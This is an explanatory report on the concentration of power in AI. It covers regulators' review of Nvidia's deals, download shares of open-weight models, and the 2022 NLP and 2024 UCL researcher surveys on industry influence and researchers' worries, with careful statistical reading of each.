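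Hugging Face is also too small for the EU's normal rules, which apply only when at least two of the companies in a deal each have EU sales of more than €250 million. The Commission reviewed the Run:ai purchase although it fell below that threshold, and Nvidia challenged the review in court. Bologa reports that the European Court of Justice is due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, European authorities will probably find it harder to examine purchases of small companies with important positions in AI. Ten civil society organisations have already asked the authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal.

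These purchases also bear on Wheeler's argument. A crash would make rivals cheaper to buy, but a company as rich as Nvidia can buy its way into a new layer of the industry even during a boom.

### How far regulators have gone

The order against Meta is the strongest action in these cases so far. None of the investigations had reached a final finding against a company by early December 2026. The French opinion is advisory and accuses nobody of breaking the law. It recommends fully using existing laws before writing new ones and monitoring large companies' investments in rival agent developers. The European Commission is separately examining how the DMA should apply to cloud computing, and the French authority wants the Commission to consider including the online marketplaces where cloud companies offer AI models.

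In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned in April 2024 about a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments in foundation models involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Its decisions since then have been cautious. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended that the authority consider special rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. That October the CMA brought Google's search business under a stricter regime but left out the Gemini assistant for the time being.

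Critics of big technology companies don't agree on what else governments should do. The Open Markets Institute, for instance, rejects public stakes in AI companies as "fundamentally unworkable" in its *The Corner Newsletter* (2026).

### Has control of open models spread?

Users who dislike OpenAI's or Google's terms can download an open-weight model instead. Many AI researchers support open models. To test whether control over these models is spread out, Longpre and colleagues analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Several members of the team worked at Hugging Face, which gave them access to internal logs.

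Raw download counts would have been misleading because some software automatically downloads the same old model repeatedly without anyone using it. The team therefore counted no more than one download per user per day, dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, and for most comparisons counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

They measured concentration with the HHI, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality with the same range. The HHI mainly reflects the size of the largest developers' shares, while the Gini coefficient reflects how downloads are distributed among all developers. Suppose ten developers each had 5 percent of downloads and 10,000 others shared the remaining half equally. The HHI would be about 0.025, or 250 on the usual scale, because no developer has a large share. The Gini coefficient would be about 0.5, because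 the ten leaders are much bigger than the rest.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Of the two HHI values for 2021, one for developers and one for countries, one was about 0.3 (3,000 on the usual scale) and the other about 0.6 (6,000). The higher value is almost certainly the one for countries, because the American share of over 60 percent alone would add more than 0.36.

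The market then became less concentrated. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, attracted thousands of hobbyists who made their own versions, and the market share of developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 percent to more than half. By 2025 the combined share of Google, Meta and OpenAI was marginal.

| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
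| Models from companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Models from individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Models from universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Models with disclosed, available training data | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Models with undisclosed training data | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The figures on training data come from 2,875 popular models that account for about half of all downloads. Disclosure fell (to 39 percent, according to the study's summary), so fewer people could find out what had gone into the models even as more people could obtain them. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded more open-weight models than truly open-source ones.

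Concentration began to rise again in 2025, this time around Chinese developers. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese models received 17.1 percent of downloads and American models 15.8 percent. Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek together received about 14 percent. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this may be a cycle in which a new technology lets many developers enter and a few then pull ahead. It is too early to tell from a single cycle.

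The table also overstates the spread, because many individual users and volunteer groups adapt models that a company trained. The most downloaded developer in the year to August 2025 was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 percent of downloads. This group repackages other developers' models so that they run more easily on personal computers. Such groups make open models far more useful, but they depend on developers such as DeepSeek or Meta to train new ones.

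### Why downloads are not usage or revenue

Download figures do not measure how much a model is used. A student who tries a model once and a company that uses it to serve a million customers may each count as one download. The figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT every day, because OpenAI runs the model on computers it rents and users don't download it.

The typical download is also very different from a frontier model. In 2025 the average downloaded model had about 20 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million. The smaller half includes many models that sort text or label images and don't compete with ChatGPT.

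Longpre and colleagues cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue (2025), who found that closed models had 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. If shares of downloads matched shares of open-model usage and revenue, DeepSeek and Qwen's combined 14 percent of downloads would equal 2.8 percent of all model usage and 0.7 percent of revenue. The real figures could be higher or lower, since many people use open models through cloud services without downloading them. Still, download shares describe only the smaller part of the market, and the Hugging Face data end in August 2025.

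Open models can earn little revenue and still affect the companies that sell closed ones. A firm that could switch to a cheap open model has a stronger bargaining position with those companies, even if it never switches. This may be the most important effect of open models, and download figures can't measure it.

### What a download frees a user from

Companies continue to release large open-weight models. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in late October (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, The Next Web, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 percent at ten times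 the cost. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines escapes the developer's control over prices and access. It also keeps its data to itself, which matters to European or American businesses that would worry about using a Chinese developer's API. It can adapt the model further, within the terms of the licence.

The user of an open-weight model still needs a computer that can run it. A compressed model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. A trillion-parameter model such as Mistral's is far too big for that. Kimi K2, an earlier Chinese model of that size, uses only 32 billion of its parameters at each step. This greatly reduces computation but saves little memory, because the other parameters usually have to stay loaded.

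Most businesses that want such a model will therefore rent computing power from a cloud company. They then depend on a cloud provider instead of a model developer. This is often a better position, because several cloud companies can offer the same open model and compete on price. Demand for rented computing also helps explain why a company might give a model away. Amazon, for example, earns money when customers rent its computers to run AI, whoever made the model.

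Even people who run small models at home rely partly on companies' work. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, analysed 7,681 accepted code changes made between March 2023 and March 2026 to llama.cpp, a free program that many people use to run language models on their own machines. Individual volunteers' share of the changes fell from about 65 percent in the early months to about 30 percent by 2026, as company employees and the core team took over more of the work.

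The program now supports 17 kinds of hardware, including chips from Apple, Intel and Huawei, so its users have more choice of chips than most cloud customers do. But the part for Nvidia's chips received about 800 changes, nearly twice as many as the part for Apple's. Developers of new models also depend on the core team to accept the code that makes their models run.

In February 2026 the core developers of a leading program for running open models at home joined Hugging Face, and seven months later Nvidia agreed to buy the company. If the deal goes through, Nvidia will employ those developers and own the main site where people find open models. It already sells most of the chips that run these models in data centres.

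## The 2022 survey of language researchers on the influence of private firms

Before ChatGPT existed, many researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the discipline that produced its underlying methods, thought that companies had too much influence over the field. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) report that about three-quarters of respondents to their May and June 2022 survey held this view, including 82 percent of academics and 58 percent of people in industry. They called the survey the NLP Community Metasurvey because they also asked respondents to guess their colleagues' opinions.

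### The statement and the people who answered

In all, 480 people completed the survey. The published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's scientific society. The team counted 6,323 people who met that standard, so about 5 percent of them took part. Among the 327 respondents, 240 worked or studied at universities, 72 worked in industry, 14 worked for non-profits or governments, and one didn't say.

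Respondents saw 32 statements, including one that private firms have "too much influence in guiding the trajectory of the field". They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The researchers deliberately left out a neutral option and told people to choose a weak answer if they leaned even slightly to one side. Anyone who couldn't choose a side could call the question ill-posed, say they didn't know enough, or decline to answer. The percentages exclude these people, who made up less than 20 percent of respondents on every question.

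The headline figure combines "agree" and "weakly agree", so it includes people whose view was something like "it depends, but probably yes". Michael and colleagues warn readers about this.

The statement is about who steers research, not about sales, prices or political power. It is also one-sided, and people tend to agree with statements they are shown. The team considered showing a random half of respondents the opposite statement to measure the effect of the wording, but decided this would complicate the analysis too much. Instead, they tested the questions on about 26 people, asked which seemed leading, and rewrote some.

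### 74 percent or 77 percent

The paper reports agreement with this statement as 74 percent in the text and 77 percent in the charts. The lower figure is most likely a share of all respondents, including those who gave no opinion. If about 4 percent gave no opinion, 77 percent of the rest would be 74 percent of the whole group.

The sector results also fit 77 percent better than 74 percent. Combining 82 percent of 240 academics with 58 percent of 72 industry respondents gives 76.5 percent. The total would be 74 percent if only three or four of the remaining 15 respondents agreed, which is possible but would make them far less critical of companies than industry staff. The 74 percent and the sector figures therefore probably don't have the same base, though the difference is too small to change any conclusion.

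### How certain the sector gap is

The sector gap, meaning the difference between academics and industry staff who give the same answer, is 24 percentage points here. Since the survey reached only some of the people in each group, part of that could be luck. The standard error of the difference between two percentages is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 240 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 72) ≈ 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points either way, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 36 points. (The true interval is slightly wider, because a few people in each group gave no opinion.)

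The gap is very unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain. A 12-point gap would be a mild difference in emphasis, while a 36-point gap would mean that academics and company researchers see their field quite differently. About 85 percent of the uncertainty, measured as variance, comes from the industry group, which is so small that five people answering the other way would have moved its figure by 7 points.

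Michael and colleagues also looked for links between respondents' characteristics, such as gender, country and seniority, and their answers to all 32 statements. With that many combinations, some links will turn up by chance. But the link between working in industry and rejecting the statement about private firms was the strongest they found, and most people would have predicted it.

The link between where respondents worked and how they answered was still weak, with a correlation of −0.25 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Respondents' other opinions were a better guide. The correlation between thinking that private firms have too much influence and thinking that the field focuses too much on making models bigger was 0.43.

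### Most industry respondents agreed too

About 42 of the 72 industry researchers who answered (58 percent) thought that private firms, presumably including their own employers, had too much influence on the field, so the gap isn't simply a dispute between universities and companies. The 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 69 percent, which means we can't be sure that a majority of all publishing company researchers would have agreed, though even the low end is nearly half.

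To qualify, industry respondents needed two recent papers at academic venues, which excluded most engineers who build products and most managers. In an earlier version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report that 62 percent of the industry respondents described their jobs as publication-oriented. People who publish for a living probably have more in common with academics than their colleagues in product teams do. If so, the survey may understate how far opinion in companies as a whole differs from opinion in universities, though it did not sample product teams to test this.

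In the same survey, 87 percent of respondents expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world in future, but only 41 percent agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems. Many of those who thought companies had too much influence must therefore have been optimistic about the technology, and a fair number must not have wanted regulation. The 41 percent is hard to interpret, though, because some respondents complained that the regulation question was too vague, since it covered everything from basic research to finished products.

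### Who would write the most-cited papers

The survey contains a second figure of 82 percent, which has nothing to do with the academics' 82 percent. It is the share of all respondents who expected the most widely cited papers of the next ten years to come from industry rather than academia. (The charts again give a higher figure, 86 percent.)

Together, the two results mean that at least roughly half of respondents both expected companies to produce the most-cited work and thought that companies had too much influence. Some explained in their comments that they didn't consider citations a good measure of a paper's value. The two views are also compatible for a simpler reason, since a researcher who expects everyone to cite Google's papers for the next decade has a good reason to worry about Google's influence.

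The forecast runs until 2032, so it's too early to judge. Stanford HAI's recent counts of the most-cited papers don't support it, but they cover all of AI, not just NLP.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

After each group of statements, respondents estimated what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree with each one. They chose from five ranges: 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 or 80–100. To get an average, the team treated each answer as the middle of its range, so "60–80 percent" counted as 70.

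The idea came from surveys in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about their own views and those of their profession. A field can have a "received wisdom" that few of its members hold, because they assume their colleagues believe it. A researcher who wrongly thinks colleagues are happy with companies' influence may keep quiet about their own concerns, or spend much of a paper defending a point most readers already accept.

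| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 77% | 61% |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers | 86% | 64% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should make understanding artificial general intelligence a priority | 58% | 56% |

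The charts show that respondents underestimated agreement about private firms by 16 percentage points and agreement about the most-cited papers by 22. They were much less accurate about scaling, where they thought nearly half of their colleagues believed that bigger models would solve almost everything, but only 17 percent did. Their estimate for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was almost exactly right.

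Part of the 16-point error comes from the method. The correct range for the statement about private firms was 60–80 percent, which the team counted as 70. Even if every respondent had picked that range, the average would have been 7 points too low. People who are unsure also tend to guess near the middle, which lowers predictions about any popular opinion. Neither effect is related to companies. The 22-point error about citations is more reliable, because the correct range was 80–100 percent, whose midpoint, 90, is above the true figure.

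Michael and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have guessed wrong because they expected more people from industry to take part. This could explain some of the error but hardly all of it. Someone who knew exactly how each sector would answer would predict 61 percent only if they thought 88 percent of respondents worked in industry. However, the question was about all active authors, not just those who took the survey. If the wider field has a larger share of company researchers than the sample did, its true level of agreement would be lower and the predictions would be less wrong than they look.

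Respondents' confidence did not predict their accuracy. The 5 percent who called themselves completely confident were off by an average of 20.9 points across the survey, while those who were slightly confident had the smallest average error, at 18.5 points. The completely confident group had only about 15 people, so this result is not very important.

### Who was missing

Americans were heavily over-represented, making up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of ACL members in 2021. Researchers in the Asia-Pacific region made up 8 percent of respondents and 26 percent of members, and those in China alone made up 3 percent of respondents and 9 percent of members. The team noticed the problem while the survey was open. One member posted the survey on the Chinese app WeChat, and the team wrote individually to many of the field's most prolific authors, including a good number in Asia,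 but few replied. The survey therefore provides very little evidence of what Chinese researchers think of private firms, even though Chinese companies have since become leading developers of open-weight models.

Twitter was probably another large source of bias. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey there, and 76 percent used the site to follow or discuss NLP. In 2022, researchers argued most publicly there about large models and the companies that built them. People who enjoyed those arguments were presumably more likely to spend 20 minutes on a survey on the same topics.

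The sample also leaned towards senior people, with 41 percent in faculty or senior managerial jobs, and the industry group was small. Michael and colleagues think that academics were probably over-represented, although they had no reliable count of active authors in each sector. They chose not to reweight the answers, partly for that reason and partly because the few respondents from an under-represented group may not be typical of it.

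These problems matter more for the overall figure than for the sector gap. If the survey mostly attracted people who were unhappy with the state of the field, agreement would be too high among both academics and industry staff, and the difference between them might not change much. For the survey to exaggerate the gap, it would have had to attract unhappy academics but contented company researchers. This could have happened if, for instance, critics in industry stayed away because they worried about criticizing their employers' influence, even anonymously. Raw percentages also can't separate the effect of someone's employer from that of their age, country or research topic.

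The team had connections to industry. Apple, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy helped to fund the work. Three of the eleven authors were at New York University during the research but listed affiliations with Google, Cohere and Anthropic by the time the paper came out in July 2023. It's hard to see how these connections could have tilted the results in companies' favour, given what the survey found. The three authors' new affiliations do show how quickly people in this field move between the two groups that the survey compares.

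### How the researchers read their results

Michael and colleagues take the answers to mean that many people in NLP expected industry's dominance to harm the field, and they suggest two possible reasons. The first is that companies alone controlled the systems that other research depended on, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The second is that popular work on pretraining was drawing attention away from other kinds of research.

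The survey has some evidence for the second reason. Besides the link with worries about scale, respondents who thought private firms had too much influence were more likely to be concerned about the carbon footprint of large models (a correlation of 0.35). Michael and colleagues also found in the 2022 version that these respondents were more likely to want ideas from subjects such as linguistics and cognitive science (0.30). They seem to object to research that needs a lot of computing power, and to companies because they lead it. But the correlations don't show whether people dislike large models because companies make them or dislike companies' influence because it leads to large models.

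The survey team describes the responses as something between sincere belief and signalling, because a person may agree with a strong statement to side with one camp in a familiar argument. They also point out that a vote can't settle whether companies have too much influence.

### Has anyone asked again?

Nobody seems to have put the same statement to NLP researchers since 2022. The closest successor is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), a survey that collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. It recruited people in similar ways and borrowed the idea of asking respondents how widely their colleagues shared their views. However, it asked what researchers mean by "intelligence" and whether current language models have it (29 percent thought so). Its sample was also mostly academic,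 with 240 people from universities and 59 from industry, counting people who worked in both in each group.

Other surveys of the field have been smaller and covered narrower subjects. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), which asked 155 researchers about collecting data from human workers, lists five recent NLP surveys with between 135 and 327 respondents, of which the 2022 metasurvey is the largest. Researchers have continued to cite the metasurvey's result about private firms, for example in the interview study *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023).

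It is a pity that the survey hasn't been repeated, because much has changed since mid-2022, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. Academics who were relaxed about companies' influence then might not be now, and the many good models that anyone can download might have reassured some who were worried. Cost can't be the main obstacle to repeating it, since the incentive was a $10 donation to charity for each respondent, $4,570 in total.

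Some prominent researchers are still unhappy with the influence of private firms. On 5 July 2026 Phil Resnik gave a keynote address at the ACL's annual meeting, which Language Log summarises in *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*. Resnik argued that computational linguistics no longer swings back and forth between rival methods, as it used to, because of the "concentration of power" and because everyone has settled on methods that need enormous resources. He also thought that the field now puts too much weight on preparing students for jobs in industry. This was one person's view, but he was addressing the same community that answered the survey four years earlier.

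## The 2024 University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers

In June and July 2024, a team from University College London (UCL) asked researchers across the whole of AI whether they agreed with a similar statement, that the technology industry "plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". A majority agreed. But when the team asked for their single biggest worry about AI, at most about one in eleven named the concentration of power, the profit motive or the behaviour of technology companies.

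The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reported the first results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) added a fuller analysis of the worries that researchers had described in their own words.

### Who answered

The team drew its sample from people who had written papers on arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their work, often before a journal or conference accepts it. It invited 99,516 people, of whom about 7,560 (7.6 percent) started the questionnaire and about 5,300 (5.3 percent) finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of those invited. Of these respondents, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations and 71 percent had PhDs, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*.

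The UCL team believes this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far, with 13 times as many respondents as the 2022 survey of language researchers. With a sample this big, chance alone would rarely move a result by more than 1.5 percentage points. But that margin is only meaningful if the people who answered resemble the 96 percent who didn't, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume the two groups differ somewhat. Suppose half of AI researchers thought industry's role was too big, and they were one and a half times as likely to respond as the other half. The survey would then show 60 percent agreement, however many people were invited.

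It isn't clear whether the survey disproportionately attracted researchers who already thought about who controls their field. It may have, because the invitation came from a department of science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other. But the questionnaire covered many subjects, including schools, copyright and military funding, so people probably didn't answer it just to criticise companies such as Google.

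The survey drew its sample from arXiv, so it could invite company researchers who post papers online without submitting them to conferences, though not those who publish nothing. This is an advantage over the 2022 method, which required two recent papers at academic venues.

### Agreement that industry's role is too big

Like the 2022 statement about private firms, this one concerns who steers research, but the answer options probably differed. In 2022 respondents had to agree, disagree or give no opinion. The UCL survey's question on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable offered "neither", which 25 percent chose. If the question about industry offered it too, as seems likely, a majority was harder to reach than in 2022, and the result shouldn't be compared with the earlier 77 percent.

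O'Donovan and colleagues show the answers in a chart and describe them in the text only as "a majority". Their discussion of differences between universities, firms and the public sector doesn't mention this statement. A breakdown by sector would have shown whether the 24-point gap between academics and industry staff in 2022 was specific to language research or exists across AI.

The overall result doesn't show whether most company staff agreed, because 77 percent of respondents worked in universities and research organisations. If 65 percent of that group had agreed and everyone else had disagreed, there would still have been a bare majority (0.65 × 0.77 ≈ 0.50). This is an extreme case, and in 2022 most industry respondents agreed too. Still, the overall majority could easily consist of a large majority of academics and a minority of company staff.

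According to Tech Brew, 54 percent of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought the two were about equal, and 9 percent thought it had more risks. If more than half of all respondents also thought industry's role was too big, at least 37 percent must have held that view while thinking AI's benefits roughly equaled or outweighed its risks.

Two-thirds also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. This surprised the UCL team, since developers of new technologies have often found it easy to blame users. But it is unclear whom respondents had in mind, and a professor thinking of OpenAI could agree without accepting any personal responsibility.

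### Open-source models

Most respondents agreed that "advanced AI models should be open-source". The text of the 2026 paper again gives no exact percentage or breakdown by sector.

The team deliberately didn't define "open source", because people in AI disagree about what it means. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), an economics paper, notes that many commentators use the term for open-weight models. Respondents who gave the same answer may have meant different things. Some may have wanted only a model they could download and adapt. Others may have wanted everything needed to rebuild it, which would be much more useful to a scientist checking a company's claims.

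The main argument against open release is that people could misuse the models. OpenAI became more secretive as its models improved, saying people might use them for things like influence campaigns. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, expected it to become "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* also records the sceptical view that OpenAI began keeping its models secret at about the time they became worth money.

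In a 2025 poll on the site YouCongress, AI experts were split on whether to ban future open-source models that could be used to create weapons of mass destruction. This suggests that many people who favour open models would make exceptions for the most dangerous ones. It doesn't contradict the UCL result, because a different group answered a much more specific question.

Some researchers surely want open models because they think companies have too much control, but others may simply want free tools for their own work, so one majority view doesn't necessarily explain the other. Open release would only partly reduce that control, because it lets more people run a model without giving more people the means to train one.

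### How the team sorted researchers' worries

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank space for the answer. Of the people whose responses the team analysed, 3,718 (87 percent) wrote something.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, describes the process in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article for the research programme Responsible AI UK. She says the team tried automated methods first but found that assigning categories by hand captured more of what people meant. The coders revised the categories as they went and ended up with 50, including one for people who weren't worried about anything and one for answers that didn't address the question.

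The team asked respondents for one thing, but each answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1).

Three categories deal directly with companies and control:

| Category | Share of answers | Approximate number | What it covers |
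|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | 3.9% | 145 | Control of AI by a few dominant actors |
| Profit-driven | 3.2% | 119 | Developing AI for commercial priorities over the public interest |
| Tech companies | 2.1% | 78 | Criticism of how large technology companies behave and what they control |

These add up to 9.2 percent, but some answers probably belong to more than one category. The true share is between 3.9 percent (if the smaller categories overlap completely with the largest) and 9.2 percent (if there is no overlap).

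Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8 percent, and the team reports that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of them, so these categories overlap little. If the three company categories overlap about as little, roughly 8 or 9 percent of respondents named companies or concentrated power as their greatest worry. Their overlap could well be larger, because someone who objects to large technology companies is quite likely to mention profit too.

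Combining categories would put companies at 8 or 9 percent, about level with misinformation, but almost any subject would look bigger if counted this way. Existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a similarly irreversible disaster, got 3.4 percent. Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, and unspecified safety fears brings the total to 11 percent, before allowing for overlap. O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize that only 3 percent of researchers put existential risk first, a figure that depends partly on counting worries about controlling AI separately.

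Complaints about companies also appear in other categories. The team's example of an answer about malicious use lists "profit-hungry corporations" and armed forces among the bad actors. In its example for the cost category, a respondent complains that only rich organisations can afford the chips, which shuts everyone else out of research. Karanam acknowledges that the coders' subjective judgement shaped the categories, and another team might have put some of these answers in different ones.

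Even so, researchers wrote much more about how people use AI than about who makes it. Slightly more named the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4 percent) than named power concentration. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for how it is used. But two-thirds wanted creators held responsible, and the team says the evidence is mixed.

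### Agreeing with a concern and naming it first

Power concentration was the greatest worry of 3.9 percent of researchers, but many more may have been concerned about it, since each person has only one greatest worry. If every researcher had the same 25 worries, all equally strong, and wrote down one at random, each worry would be named by about 4 percent of them even though they all shared it. The 3.9 percent figure is therefore compatible with nearly everyone being concerned about power concentration, and also with hardly anyone else being concerned, so the free-text answers can't replace the question about agreement.

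Other subjects in the survey showed the same pattern. When the team offered a list of possible harms, 77 percent of researchers selected misinformation and 65 percent selected the use of personal data without consent, Tech Brew reports. In the free-text answers, the figures were 8.8 percent for misinformation and 4.0 percent for privacy. The low free-text figure for misinformation doesn't mean that researchers are unconcerned about it.

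The two questions about companies also differ in subject, as the statement is about priorities for AI research and the free-text question is about AI as a whole. A researcher who can get funding only for language models may be fed up with industry's role and still think that mass unemployment would be worse. The category closest to the statement, concerns about research norms and direction, got 0.9 percent, or about 33 people. One of them wrote that the "leading edge of research is not in universities".

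Agreement is limited as evidence because agreeing with a statement takes almost no effort. The 340 or so mentions of companies and concentrated power are stronger evidence, since respondents raised the subject without being asked about it.

The two kinds of answer can differ widely on existential risk. In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and half of them put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that this led to headlines saying researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The UCL team presents its own 3 percent figure as a corrective. But the two results are compatible, because a researcher can see a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The 3.9 percent figure for power concentration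 is likewise compatible with a majority thinking industry's role is too big.

### Where academics and company researchers differed

Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They also differed a little in what they named as their own greatest worry.

| | Universities and research organisations | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Hype is the greatest worry | 4% | 7% |
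| Jobs are the greatest worry | 7% | 9% |
| Environmental harm is the greatest worry | 2% | 0% |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% | 43% |

The result for hype may be because people who build the products see most clearly what the advertising leaves out, even though companies do much of the hyping. Researchers' opinions about AGI made a bigger difference than where they worked. Hype was the main worry of 10 percent of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable and 2 percent of those who did.

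The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others. With 50 categories to compare, a few gaps will appear by chance. O'Donovan and colleagues give a p-value of 0.00002 for both hype and the environment, meaning that a gap at least that large would be very unlikely if the groups had the same views. But they give the same value for an unrelated comparison about privacy, and three identical values would be quite a coincidence, so it is safer not to rely on the precise number. They give no p-value for jobs, and a 2-point gap would be about the size of the margin of error even if all the respondents outside academia had worked in firms.

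The sectors gave similar answers about training data. The 4-point difference over permission wasn't statistically significant, and only one in four of all respondents thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images.

Among people who gave an opinion, about 49 percent of both the British public and academics wanted to require explicit permission, compared with about 45 percent of company researchers. Researchers look stricter than the public in the raw figures because 25 percent of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5 percent of researchers, which lowers the public's figure to 37 percent. Tech Brew reports that 25 percent of industry researchers and 20 percent of the public favoured unrestricted training, but without the "don't know" answers the figures are nearly equal, at about 26 percent and 27 percent.

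Similar proportions in each sector also agreed that most people don't understand the potential risks of AI, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Karanam found that about the same share of researchers in universities and companies put existential risk first. So although company researchers tend to think the public worries too much, they seem to worry about much the same things as university researchers.

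All of these gaps are much smaller than the 24-point gap in 2022, but most could not have been that large. If only 4 percent of people name a worry first, the groups can't differ by 24 points on it. The permission question is a fairer comparison, because nearly half of each group chose the same answer and the rule would restrict AI companies directly. If company researchers simply sided with their employers, they should have favored unrestricted training much more than academics did. They didn't, which suggests that the 2022 gap had something to do with influence over research in particular, though the two surveys asked different people in different years.

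### Researchers who are harder to reach

O'Donovan and colleagues worry that surveys like theirs will become more difficult. More than three-quarters of their respondents worked in universities, while AI research is moving into companies that have reasons to keep it secret. A team that finds researchers through their papers will miss anyone whose employer has stopped them publishing, and these people often work on the most advanced models.

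Company researchers can still speak publicly. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research if necessary. But the signatures don't show how many colleagues read the statement and disagreed, which a survey can estimate.

The UCL team also warns that respondents will have understood the same words differently. Some work on theory and others apply particular systems, so even "AI" may not have meant the same thing to everyone. Comparisons with the public are especially uncertain, since researchers probably read a question about explaining an AI system's decisions more technically than other people do.

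The answers are also more than two years old and predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that time, 40 percent of respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 percent agreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two results can't be used to measure a change, because opposing maximum speed is a much milder position than wanting to slow down. But researchers who have become more worried about the pace of development may also have changed their minds about the companies that set it.

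## Trust in AI companies among experts and the US public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation. In the survey, 60 percent of AI experts at US colleges and universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. A survey of machine-learning researchers five years earlier had found hardly any difference in trust between academic and industry researchers.

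### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers in September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. They emailed 3,030 people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 17 percent took part.

Respondents were asked to suppose that an organisation was in a position to strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted it to do so "in the best interests of the public". The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) through 1 (not too much) and 2 (a fair amount) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated only five randomly chosen organisations, so most of the researchers' scores below come from 100 to 130 people.

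Zhang and a colleague had asked 2,000 American adults similar questions in 2018, which allows a rough comparison:

| Organisation | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | 1.35 |
| An intergovernmental research body like CERN | 2.08 | 1.27 |
| European Union | 1.98 | not asked |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | not asked in this form |
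| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.24 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | not asked |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
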